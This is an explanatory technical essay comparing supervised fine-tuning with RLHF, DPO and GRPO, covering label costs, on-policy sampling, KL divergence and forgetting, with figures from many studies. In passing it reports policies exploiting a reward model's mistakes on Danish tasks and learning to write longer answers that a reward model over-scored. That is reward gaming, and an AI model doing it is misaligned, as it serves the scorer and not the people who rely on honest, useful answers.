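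All their runs used the same set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. For SFT alone, the teacher answered every prompt. For AI feedback, the teacher answered 10% of the prompts for an initial round of SFT, and the critic compared answers to the other 90%. Sharma and colleagues then trained on the critic's choices with DPO. They chose the 10/90 split because SFT on 10% of the prompts did nearly as well as SFT on all of them.

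With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, feedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval by more than 10 percentage points over SFT for every base model except Llama 7B, which gained much less. But SFT alone on answers written by GPT-4 matched or beat that combination for every base model. When GPT-4 or Claude was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing to SFT, even though the critic was also the AlpacaEval judge, with the same instructions, which should have favored the models trained on its choices.

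These results fit the break-even calculation. A strong teacher has a large lead over a 7-billion-parameter student, so the student gains more from imitating the teacher than from choosing between its own mediocre answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback improves the student, but too few of its samples are good enough for it to catch up with a model that imitates the teacher. If the student's samples had included answers better than the teacher's, feedback could have beaten imitation.

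The pairing method may also have reduced the benefit of feedback when the same model was both teacher and critic. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, which worked better than two student answers. If GPT-4 fills both roles, it will presumably choose its own answer most of the time. The student can learn little from those choices that it couldn't learn by imitating GPT-4's answers.

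The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 68.5% on pairs containing Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% on its own pairs and 47.6% on Mistral's. Llama therefore gained little from feedback mainly because of the model itself, rather than the answers in the pairs.

Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their conclusion to human raters. People may lack the knowledge or the motivation to write a detailed answer to every question, but still prefer a detailed answer when they see one. The researchers suggest this mismatch explains why RLHF works. Their experiment shows that a difference between teacher and critic can produce the whole advantage of feedback, but it can't measure the gap between what a person writes and what the same person prefers.

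A more recent experiment gave SFT the stronger teacher and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Command R7B, a model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit or a banned word. One run imitated answers written by GPT-OSS-120B. The other used GRPO, with the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B checking each answer against a list of requirements. The reward was the share of requirements that the answer met. The researchers tested both on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, and on mathematics problems that neither run had trained on:

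| Training | IFEval | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.89% | 87.60% | 35.67% |
| SFT on answers from the 120B model | 81.93% | 83.60% | 31.83% |
| Reinforcement learning with the 20B verifier | 84.20% | 89.60% | 39.33% |

The smaller model's judgments thus helped more than the larger model's answers. But a third model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the checklists, and much of the gain came from them. In shorter runs with the same verifier, the score on IFEval was 82.41% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 75.07% with checklists from the untrained Command R7B. The SFT run had no comparable help. The two runs also differed in their use of fresh samples and bad answers, so the 2.3-point gap between them on IFEval doesn't measure an advantage of judging over writing.

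Dash and colleagues also found that a fairly inaccurate judge can be useful. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole answers without a checklist, it accepted only 47.7% of the answers that met every requirement and rejected 66.2% of those that didn't. Averaged over the two kinds of answer, it was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training on its judgments still raised the IFEval score from 73.89% to 80.80%. The judge may have been better than these figures suggest, since it may have rejected some answers for faults in content that the program ignores.

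A judge can be too weak for reinforcement learning to help. When the untrained Command R7B judged its own answers using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, its score after training was 73.83%, almost exactly what it was before.

Sharma and colleagues found almost no benefit from feedback when the same model wrote the answers and judged them, but Dash and colleagues found that learning from a weaker judge worked better than learning from a stronger writer. The tasks and checklists could explain the difference. The sampling could too, since Sharma and colleagues collected their pairs once, while Dash and colleagues kept sampling new answers for 500 steps.

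AI models may also be worse judges than people with similar writing ability. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, summarization, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. In one version of each task they wrote an answer, and in another they chose between answers. On 10 datasets, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing between them. Both models showed this pattern on 7 datasets. On one summarization dataset, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

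This supports Sharma and colleagues' caution about extending results from AI judges to human ones. It is weaker evidence that people judge better than they write. The human answers came mostly from the original datasets, while crowd workers made the choices, so the study does not compare the two abilities in the same person. The two scores also measure different things, because an open question may have many acceptable answers while a multiple-choice question has only one. The same crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human-written ones, as we would expect if people can recognize better answers than people usually write. But one common reason they gave was that GPT-4's answers were longer.

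### Demonstrators don't know what the model knows

John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, made a different argument in a 2023 talk. Suppose a demonstrator, who can't tell what the model learned in pretraining, gives the correct birth year of an obscure poet. If the model already learned the year, SFT trains it to report what it learned, but otherwise SFT trains it to state a specific year without any basis. Writing "I don't know" instead would train a model that had learned the year to withhold it.

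Reinforcement learning can avoid this, because the model answers first and the score depends on what it said. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that is right with probability $q$ does better by answering when

$$q-c\,(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The rater needs to know whether the answer is correct, but not what the model knows.

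Schulman's argument would hold even if people wrote perfectly. Training on a flawless encyclopedia entry still teaches a model to guess if the entry contains facts the model never learned. So if reinforcement learning produces more factually accurate models than supervised fine-tuning, that alone isn't evidence that raters judge better than they write. Reinforcement learning also doesn't automatically discourage guessing. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a model never does worse by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Comparisons also fail to discourage guessing when raters can't tell that a confident answer is false.

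Nakano and colleagues reduced both problems in WebGPT. Demonstrators and the model used the same browser and saw nearly the same information, so demonstrations rarely had to depend on knowledge the model couldn't look up. Answers also came with references, which let raters check claims without doing their own research.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested part of Schulman's argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it could already recall and facts it couldn't. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it could previously recall. This supports the claim that imitation can make a model less truthful when demonstrations go beyond its knowledge. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that feedback would have prevented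 these errors.

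## Comparisons are cheaper and more numerous than demonstrations

Even if people wrote responses as well as they judge them, comparisons might still train the better model, because people can usually make them faster and the same budget would buy more of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, gives the standard argument: asking users to write ideal responses at scale is "prohibitively expensive and cognitively demanding", so developers collect comparisons instead. This explains RLHF's advantage only if the extra comparisons make up for how little information each one contains.

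### Information per label

A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it contains at most one bit of information. Mistakes reduce this. If either response is equally likely to be better and a rater picks the better one with probability $p$, the choice contains

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which one is better. At $p=0.75$, that is only 0.19 bits.

A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. If the model gives each token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of 1/8, each token contains 3 bits that the model could not predict, and the whole demonstration contains 300. But most of those bits reflect choices unrelated to quality, such as writing "begins" instead of "starts" or putting the date first. SFT trains the model to reproduce all of the writer's choices, whether or not they affect quality.

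This makes the two kinds of label hard to compare by counting bits. Even if only 1% (another assumed figure) of the demonstration's 300 bits concerned quality, the demonstration would contain as much useful information as 16 choices at 75% accuracy.

The bit count does put a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed. Picking out one of a million possible rules for what makes a response good takes at least 20 error-free comparisons, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. If the comparisons are only 75% accurate, it takes at least 106. A single perfect demonstration could be enough if each rule recommended a different response.

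Rankings produce comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. But some of these pairs are redundant. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. A ranking is one of $K!$ possible orders, so it contains at most $\log_2 K!$ bits, which is 4.6 for four responses and 18.5 for nine.

So for InstructGPT, the upper estimate of 1.2 million pairs contained at most about 610,000 bits, or 48 bits for every demonstration in the SFT dataset. The overlap also caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass through the data when InstructGPT's developers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent. Grouping all the pairs from one prompt into a single training example fixed this.

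A trained reward model can then score any number of new responses, but those scores add no information about what raters want, because the model computes them from the comparisons and from what it learned in pretraining. Similarly, pollsters can survey 1,000 people, fit a formula and apply it to ten million voters, but they still have answers from only 1,000 people. If raters wrongly favored confident answers, the reward model will probably repeat that mistake across all its scores.

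### Cost per label

In the book-summarization study, Wu and colleagues estimated that labelers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including the reading, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a comparison 4. Labelers who made three comparisons per passage had to read it only once, so each comparison took 1.8 minutes. They also tried collecting several demonstrations per passage, but stopped because the summaries were too similar. Ziegler and colleagues also saved reading time by having raters choose among four responses at once.

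Comparisons save less time when the responses take long to check. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues report that a demonstration took about 15 minutes. A comparison took about 10, because raters had to read two answers along with their references. At those speeds, the 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours, more than twice the roughly 1,550 hours for the 6,209 demonstrations.

AI labelers have different costs from human ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a comparison may cost more than a demonstration, because the model has to read several responses. But *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found that GPT-4o's comparisons cost about half as much as its demonstrations.

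| Task | Demonstration | Comparison | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, one comparison each | 6.5 min | 4 min | 1.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Book passages, three comparisons each | 6.5 min | 1.8 min | 3.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Answers with references | 15 min | 10 min | 1.5 | Nakano and colleagues |
| School mathematics, labeled by GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 | Raghavendra and colleagues |

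Published prices for human comparisons vary widely. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a comparison of two Reddit summaries costs $0.67, based on Google Cloud's price list rather than actual spending. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price at $1 or more and sometimes over $10, compared with less than a cent for an AI label.

*Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes preference data as much more expensive than SFT data, citing an estimate that Llama 2's preference data cost $8 million. That is the cost of a whole dataset, so each comparison could still have been cheaper than a demonstration. But developers who use comparisons don't necessarily spend less on labels overall.

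### What the same hours would have bought

Nakano and colleagues published enough figures for a rough estimate of how WebGPT would have turned out if all the labor had gone into demonstrations. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. At 10 minutes each, these took 2,667 hours, enough time for another 10,667 demonstrations at 15 minutes each. The number of demonstrations would have risen from 6,209 to 16,876, or 1.44 doublings.

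Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13, on a scale where a one-point lead means a 73% win rate. Assume that this trend continues beyond the largest dataset they tried. The extra demonstrations would then add

$$1.44\times0.13\approx0.19,$$

and the new imitation model would beat the old one about 55% of the time. The PPO model, which used the comparisons, beat it 58% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the extra labor alone could therefore have produced more than half of PPO's advantage.

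The best-of-64 system is harder to explain this way. Its 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points. On the same assumption, an imitation model would need about 345,000 demonstrations to match it. The system also wrote 64 answers to each question, so its lead isn't due to the comparisons alone.

The result does not depend much on how quickly people can make comparisons. If comparisons had been 3.6 times as fast as demonstrations, as in the book study, the same 16,000 would have taken as long as 4,400 demonstrations. Those demonstrations would have given the imitation model a win rate of 52.5% instead of 55%. The quality of the baseline may matter more. Nakano and colleagues report that tuning the imitation model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had seen between it and the PPO model.

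### Does SFT keep improving with more demonstrations?

If RLHF wins mainly because demonstrations are scarce, SFT should catch up when it gets more of them. LIMA, an influential 2023 result, suggested that extra demonstrations soon stop helping. According to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples could match models trained on more than 50,000 noisy ones. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that a tenth of their prompts was nearly enough for SFT.

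More recent studies have found very different saturation points. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) covers mathematics and code, *SWE-Master* (2026) covers software repair, and *EvoLM* (2025) covers reasoning in models with up to 4 billion parameters. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) tests models on images of physical fields, and *SFT-TA* (2025) trains them to identify themes in text.

| Study | Number of demonstrations | Result |
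|---|---|---|
| *SFT-TA* | 100 to 900 | Little improvement after about 300 |
| *PhysFieldBench* | 450 to 4,500 | Score rose from 1.7 to 47.7, but only 1.75 points came from the last doubling |
| *SWE-Master* | 0 to 60,000 | Share of problems solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%, leveling off after 48,000 |
| *EvoLM* | 50,000 to 400,000 | Steady gains on familiar tasks, unstable or worse results on others |
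| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 36,000 to 2.2 million | Still improving at the largest size |

LIMA's result does not hold for every task. A narrow task may need only a few hundred demonstrations, while competition mathematics can use millions. In a regression on the seven AceReason datasets, adding new prompts had a larger effect than adding more responses to the same prompts. This matters for InstructGPT because its comparisons brought in many new prompts as well as a new kind of label.

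More demonstrations can also make a model worse at tasks they don't cover. In *PhysFieldBench*, the last doubling of the demonstrations raised the score on the trained tasks from 52.6 to 58.2 but lowered it on the others from 25.8 to 16.2. In one experiment, *EvoLM* divided 100,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning with a verifier. Performance on familiar tasks improved until SFT's share reached about 70%, while performance on unfamiliar tasks was best at 10%.

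Reinforcement learning raised the AceReason team's model from 48.4% to 64.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, even after SFT on 2.2 million demonstrations. The same recipe had added slightly less, 14.6 points, to a weaker SFT model. On one version of a coding benchmark, though, the stronger SFT model gained less, 8.4 points compared with 14.2. *EvoLM* similarly reports that reinforcement learning helped less after more SFT. SFT may even be the better choice when there is little data. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that it beat GRPO on small datasets for models that reason about images, while GRPO gained more from large datasets.

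DeepSeek-R1 wrote the AceReason demonstrations, so they show that demonstrations are no longer scarce when a strong model can write them, but not how far SFT would improve with millions of human-written ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, well-known SFT datasets have grown from 52,000 examples to over a million, and models now write better responses at scale than most people can. Scarcity therefore explains the results of 2020 to 2022 more plausibly than it explains today's.

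Comparisons have diminishing returns too. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue text in a given style, raters preferred the model trained on 20,000 human choices to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% or 53% of the time, depending on the style.

### Experiments with equal budgets

Wu and colleagues came closest to a fair test with human raters, because the same labelers produced both demonstrations and comparisons, and they plotted quality against labeling time. Training on an equal mix of the two worked as well as training on demonstrations alone at 10,000 labels, and better at 20,000. By their timings, the mix took about 690 hours of labeling instead of 1,080 for 10,000 labels, and about 1,380 instead of 2,170 for 20,000.

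The low cost of comparisons can't explain why the mixture did better at 20,000 labels, because both models used the same number of labels. Although each comparison contained less than one bit of information, replacing 10,000 demonstrations with as many comparisons improved the model. Either the comparisons contained more useful information or the training method made better use of them. But this result comes from one task and one model size, and every reinforcement learning run started from a model trained on demonstrations.

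Raghavendra and colleagues tested many more budgets, from 100 to 20,000 examples, in over 1,000 training runs with models under 10 billion parameters. They varied the split between SFT and DPO on summarization, helpfulness, instruction-following and school mathematics. SFT alone did best below 1,000 examples, but the best share for comparisons grew as budgets increased beyond that. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

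These results also used the same price for a comparison and a demonstration, so the advantage of comparisons didn't depend on a lower price. But comparisons worked badly on their own. On mathematics, DPO without SFT did little to teach the base model to reason step by step, and spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised scores by 15–20%.

The team then varied the assumed price of a demonstration from a fifth of the price of a comparison to ten times as much. Spending most of the budget on SFT was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Their estimate of real human prices is shaky. They took $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration from a project on building benchmarks and $0.67 per comparison from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They say a demonstration costs between 1 and 2 times as much as a comparison, but these figures imply 0.75 to 1.5 times.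 For summarization, the two kinds of label also differed in source as well as price, since Reddit posters wrote the demonstrations and paid raters made the comparisons.

A clean experiment would have the same people spend equal time writing demonstrations and comparing responses, on the same prompts. It would repeat this for several amounts of time and train on the two kinds of label as similarly as possible. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with human raters.

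### Why cheap labels can look like accurate ones

Suppose one rater charges $7 per comparison and chooses correctly 71% of the time, while others charge $1 and choose correctly 60% of the time. If seven of the cheaper raters vote on a pair and make their mistakes independently, the majority is also right 71% of the time, for the same $7. Someone who knew only the total cost and the quality of the trained model couldn't tell which raters had made the comparisons.

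The same problem affects any claim that comparisons improve a model more per dollar than demonstrations, because raters might judge better than they write, or they might do both equally well but judge faster. The 20,000-label result is informative because it compares equal numbers of labels, which removes the effect of price.

Another approach is to keep adding labels until neither method improves. Lower prices let a developer reach that point sooner, but they don't change how good the final model is. If people judge better than they write, SFT should level off at a lower quality. The training method could also cause this, so a lower final level for SFT would rule out price as the explanation without proving that raters' judgment was responsible. Wu and colleagues stopped at 20,000 labels, when SFT's returns were diminishing but its final level was still unknown.

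## Training on the model's own samples

SFT on demonstrations trains a model on text someone else wrote, while RLHF trains it on text it has just produced. This difference could give RLHF an advantage even if raters wrote as well as they judge and every label cost the same.

Training data is on-policy if it comes from the current version of the model. In practice there are degrees:

| Source of the samples | Example |
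|---|---|
| A person or another model | SFT on demonstrations, or DPO on a public dataset |
| The starting model | DPO on pairs that the SFT model wrote before training began |
| A recent version of the model | Sampling again every epoch, or every 100 updates |
| The current version | GRPO with new samples for every update |

The table doesn't show what scores the samples, which is a reward model in RLHF and a stronger language model in on-policy distillation. A reward model's scores add no information about what raters want, so if fresh samples help, they must help for some other reason.

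### Why fresh samples might help

Training on the model's own samples may help because the feedback then concerns answers the model is likely to give. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers cites an invented source, but partway through training the share has grown to one in five. About two such answers would appear in 1,000 pairs from the starting model, compared with about 400 in 1,000 pairs from the partly trained model. With the newer pairs, training with a scorer that penalizes invented sources could quickly make them rare again.

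Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this idea into a theorem about coverage. The reference policy covers a policy $\pi$ if, for some constant $C$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C,$$

so that no answer is vastly more likely under $\pi$ than under the reference policy. They prove that DPO can be sure of finding the best policy only if one such bound holds for every possible policy. For RLHF, it is enough that the bound holds for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

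DPO can move probability to an answer that nobody has judged. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B almost 50% each and answer C one in a million, so all the comparisons are between A and B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives A two thirds and B one third has the same loss as one that gives A 6%, B 3% and C 91%. The KL penalty in RLHF is much larger for the second policy, whose divergence from the reference is about 12.3, compared with 0.06 for the first. RLHF estimates this penalty from fresh samples from the policy, so the penalty rises once the policy starts producing C.

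Song and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that uses fresh, unscored samples only to compute the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, this version beat ordinary DPO with GPT-4 as the judge and stayed closer to the reference policy. So at least some of the benefit of fresh samples may come from limiting drift. The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it looks, because $C$ can be enormous even for policies with a modest KL divergence.

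On-policy training may also keep a model close to its starting point without any penalty for moving away. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model in KL divergence. Say a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct samples gives a 75/25 mixture of the two correct answers, with a divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model. A model that perfectly imitates a demonstrator who always writes the rarer answer is just as correct, but its divergence is 2.30 nats. The paper also proves that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy, though the proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which may not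 be true for a neural network.

The last proposed reason is about the direction of the KL divergence. The best policy for the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and maximizing that objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. SFT on samples from $\pi^*$ would minimize the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the difference is which distribution the samples come from. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so it heavily penalizes a policy that misses something the target does (mode-covering). Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, so it mainly penalizes a policy for producing things the target avoids (mode-seeking).

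Suppose a formal letter and a friendly letter would both be good, but a letter that mixes the two styles would be bad. Compare two imperfect policies with the target:

| | Formal | Friendly | Mixed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that commits | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Policy that spreads out | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

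If a model could represent only the two imperfect policies, minimizing forward KL would select the one that writes a bad letter a third of the time, while minimizing reverse KL would select the one that nearly always writes a formal letter. But if the model can represent the target exactly, the two objectives have the same optimum, because both divergences are zero at the target.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that the direction can matter anyway, because training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. Their formulas give the effect of a single gradient step. Start with 50% formal letters, 10% friendly and 40% mixed, and use a learning rate of 1:

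| | Formal | Friendly | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| After one forward-KL step | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| After one reverse-KL step | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Reverse KL removes bad letters much faster. It does so by making formal letters far more common than in the target, and later steps would have to reverse that excess.

In this explanation, the two directions have the same target. In a real comparison of SFT with RLHF, the targets differ too, because the demonstrations come from people, not from $\pi^*$. A difference in results could therefore come from either the direction or the target.

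### When fresh samples matter

Tajwar and colleagues used simple tasks with a known reward to test whether fresh samples help more when the reference policy rarely produces good answers. In one task, the best response was the shortest possible, which the reference policy seldom wrote. In another, the best response was about 203 tokens long, the average length in the data. The researchers still trained the policies with a reward model fitted to comparisons, as in RLHF, but they could measure progress by the true reward.

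The researchers varied the age of the samples by changing how many responses they collected in each batch. They divided each batch into groups of 64 and made one update per group. With a batch of 64, every update used fresh samples, but with a batch of 256, the policy had already changed three times before the fourth update.

When the shortest response was best, PPO improved faster with smaller batches. When an average-length response was best, the age of the samples made little difference, and some of the runs with fresher samples were less stable. Fresh samples had a larger advantage when the researchers shortened most of the responses in the comparison data, making them unlike the reference policy's writing. Fresh samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model follow general instructions, with a reward model used in place of human raters.

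Reusing each sample did less harm than training on old samples. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because of its clipping rule. A method that imitated the best of several samples did better with two updates per sample than with one, but many more updates worsened its results. The study found a separate benefit from training the model to make bad answers less likely.

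These results complicate the popular explanation of RLHF's advantage, which is that raters judge answers better than they write them. Answers that raters can recognize as good but couldn't write are probably rare in the output of a model trained on the raters' demonstrations. Fresh samples would then matter most when raters judge much better than they write, so an experiment without fresh samples could underestimate how much good judgment helps.

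### Same loss, same comparisons

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In most experiments, the loss was IPO, a relative of DPO. They used four sets of preference comparisons, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. Offline runs trained directly on these comparisons. Online runs sampled new pairs of responses from the current policy, and a preference model fitted to the same comparisons chose the winners. An 11-billion-parameter model, instead of human raters, labeled the original comparisons and judged the trained policies.

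At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, so drift from that model can't alone explain the gap. The online policies' best results were also better on all four datasets, though by less on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

They then tested five possible explanations:

- **Coverage.** Online training might see a wider range of responses. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. It had the same responses and the same labels as the online policy but usually did much worse. On Chatbot Arena it came close.
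- **Quality.** The offline responses might just be too poor. But training on pairs written by a finished online policy, which was much better, improved only slightly on the SFT model.
- **Accuracy.** The separate preference model was better than the offline policies at picking the winner of a pair. But among offline policies, those that picked winners more accurately did not write better responses.
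- **The loss.** The gap might be specific to losses that contrast two responses. When the researchers trained policies only to imitate the winner, it persisted on two of the three datasets they tried. However, the shuffled data now worked about as well as online training.
- **Scale.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

The shuffling experiment is the most informative because it changed only the order of the pairs, so it also rules out the preference model as the cause. But the result under the imitation loss shows that order isn't always important. Coverage may be enough to explain the gap for a method that resembles SFT.

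Offline policies correctly ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the comparison data, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly yet wrote better responses. This is possible because ranking depends only on relative probabilities. If training cuts the probability of a good response from 10% to 2% and that of a bad one from 10% to 0.1%, the policy has learned to rank them correctly but writes the good one less often. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the winning responses did fall during training, most sharply in the offline runs.

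In the best fixed datasets, at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model or something close to it, so the data was nearly on-policy at the start of training. Shuffling the online data slightly also did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from exactly the current version of the model. Both this study and Tajwar and colleagues' study used models that were small even in 2024, and neither tested long chains of reasoning.

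### How fresh is fresh enough?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the samples to match the copy in training. They call the settings between offline and online "semi-online". A program checked the answers to math problems, and a reward model scored the answers to general requests.

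| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, samples from the starting model | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new sampler every 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| DPO, new sampler every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new sampler every 5 updates | Not tested | 78.7% |
| DPO, new sampler every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new sampler every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

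Samples from the starting model were clearly not enough, but in mathematics, samples up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones. In some runs the reference policy changed along with the sampler, so the sampler may not explain all of the improvement. On general requests, the reward model gave longer answers higher scores and the policies learned to write them, though the win rates in the table correct for length.

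Tajwar and colleagues had found that samples only a few updates old could slow training. The two results may be compatible, because Llama already solved nearly half of the mathematics problems and so didn't have to search for rare answers. Lanchantin and colleagues also compared finished models, not how fast they learned.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a different result in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They wanted to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. Starting from GRPO, they removed the KL penalty and the comparison with the group's average, and rewarded an answer only if it was correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. These changes reduced GRPO to SFT on the model's own answers that met both conditions, with new samples at every step.

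Zhao and colleagues' method cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%. ThinkPrune, a reinforcement learning method with the same kind of length limit, reached 56.8% accuracy with an average of 2,806 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call their method reward-free, but accepting or rejecting an answer amounts to a reward of 1 or 0. The method is as much reinforcement learning as SFT because it applies the SFT loss to on-policy samples, so the usual distinction between the two doesn't help much here.

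They also ran a version with the same filter that collected new samples only once every 50 steps' worth of questions. Accuracy dropped substantially and the answers got only a little shorter. Samples 50 steps old were therefore too old here, although Lanchantin and colleagues could use samples 100 updates old. The loss and the task were different, and there is probably no general answer to how fresh samples must be. The model could already solve most of the problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about using on-policy SFT to learn something new.

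The evidence from languages other than English is weaker. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on answers that a reward model had ranked. The model's average score across seven languages rose by about 0.4 points when it trained on its own answers in those languages, and by 0.2 when it trained on answers written by a 3-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the answers rather than their quality. But the difference is small, and the other model was a third of the size, so its answers may well have been worse.

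They also found a case in which fresher samples didn't help. On Danish tasks, DPO on pairs from the starting model gained about 0.6 points, while DPO with continual sampling stayed within 0.2 points of the original score. They suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The result comes from one language, and the run with continual sampling drew 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

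### Forgetting

A model can lose old abilities while it learns a new task. Evaluations of general assistants cover many kinds of request, so a method that preserves more of those abilities can score higher even if it teaches the new task no better.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and the other on the starting model's own correct answers. GRPO generally matched the gains of both on the new task, with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT on the larger model's answers improved instruction-following more than GRPO did, but it also caused the most forgetting.

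So it isn't enough for the model to have written the training data at some point. Sampling again at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially, however. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference, except for the Llama models when they trained on instruction-following. A lower learning rate made SFT forget less, but then it didn't learn the new task as well. (Zhang and colleagues also report severe forgetting under SFT, but their learning rate for SFT was 40 times the one for DPO.)

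The usual intuition about KL divergence predicts the opposite result, that forward KL, which is mode-covering, should preserve old behavior, while reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, should abandon it for the new task. Chen and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve that had to move from an old task to a new one. By the time the policy had mostly learned the new task, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two bell curves, one for each task, forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new task, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the new curve into place and left the old one almost unchanged. A language model is probably more like the second case, but it is much more complex than these one-dimensional simulations.

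Shenfeld and colleagues also found less forgetting under GRPO than under SFT, both in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, chemistry and tool use and in a robot-control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs. On the chemistry task, they also tested the effects of fresh samples and wrong answers separately. On-policy training that ignored wrong answers retained about as much as GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers behaved like SFT.

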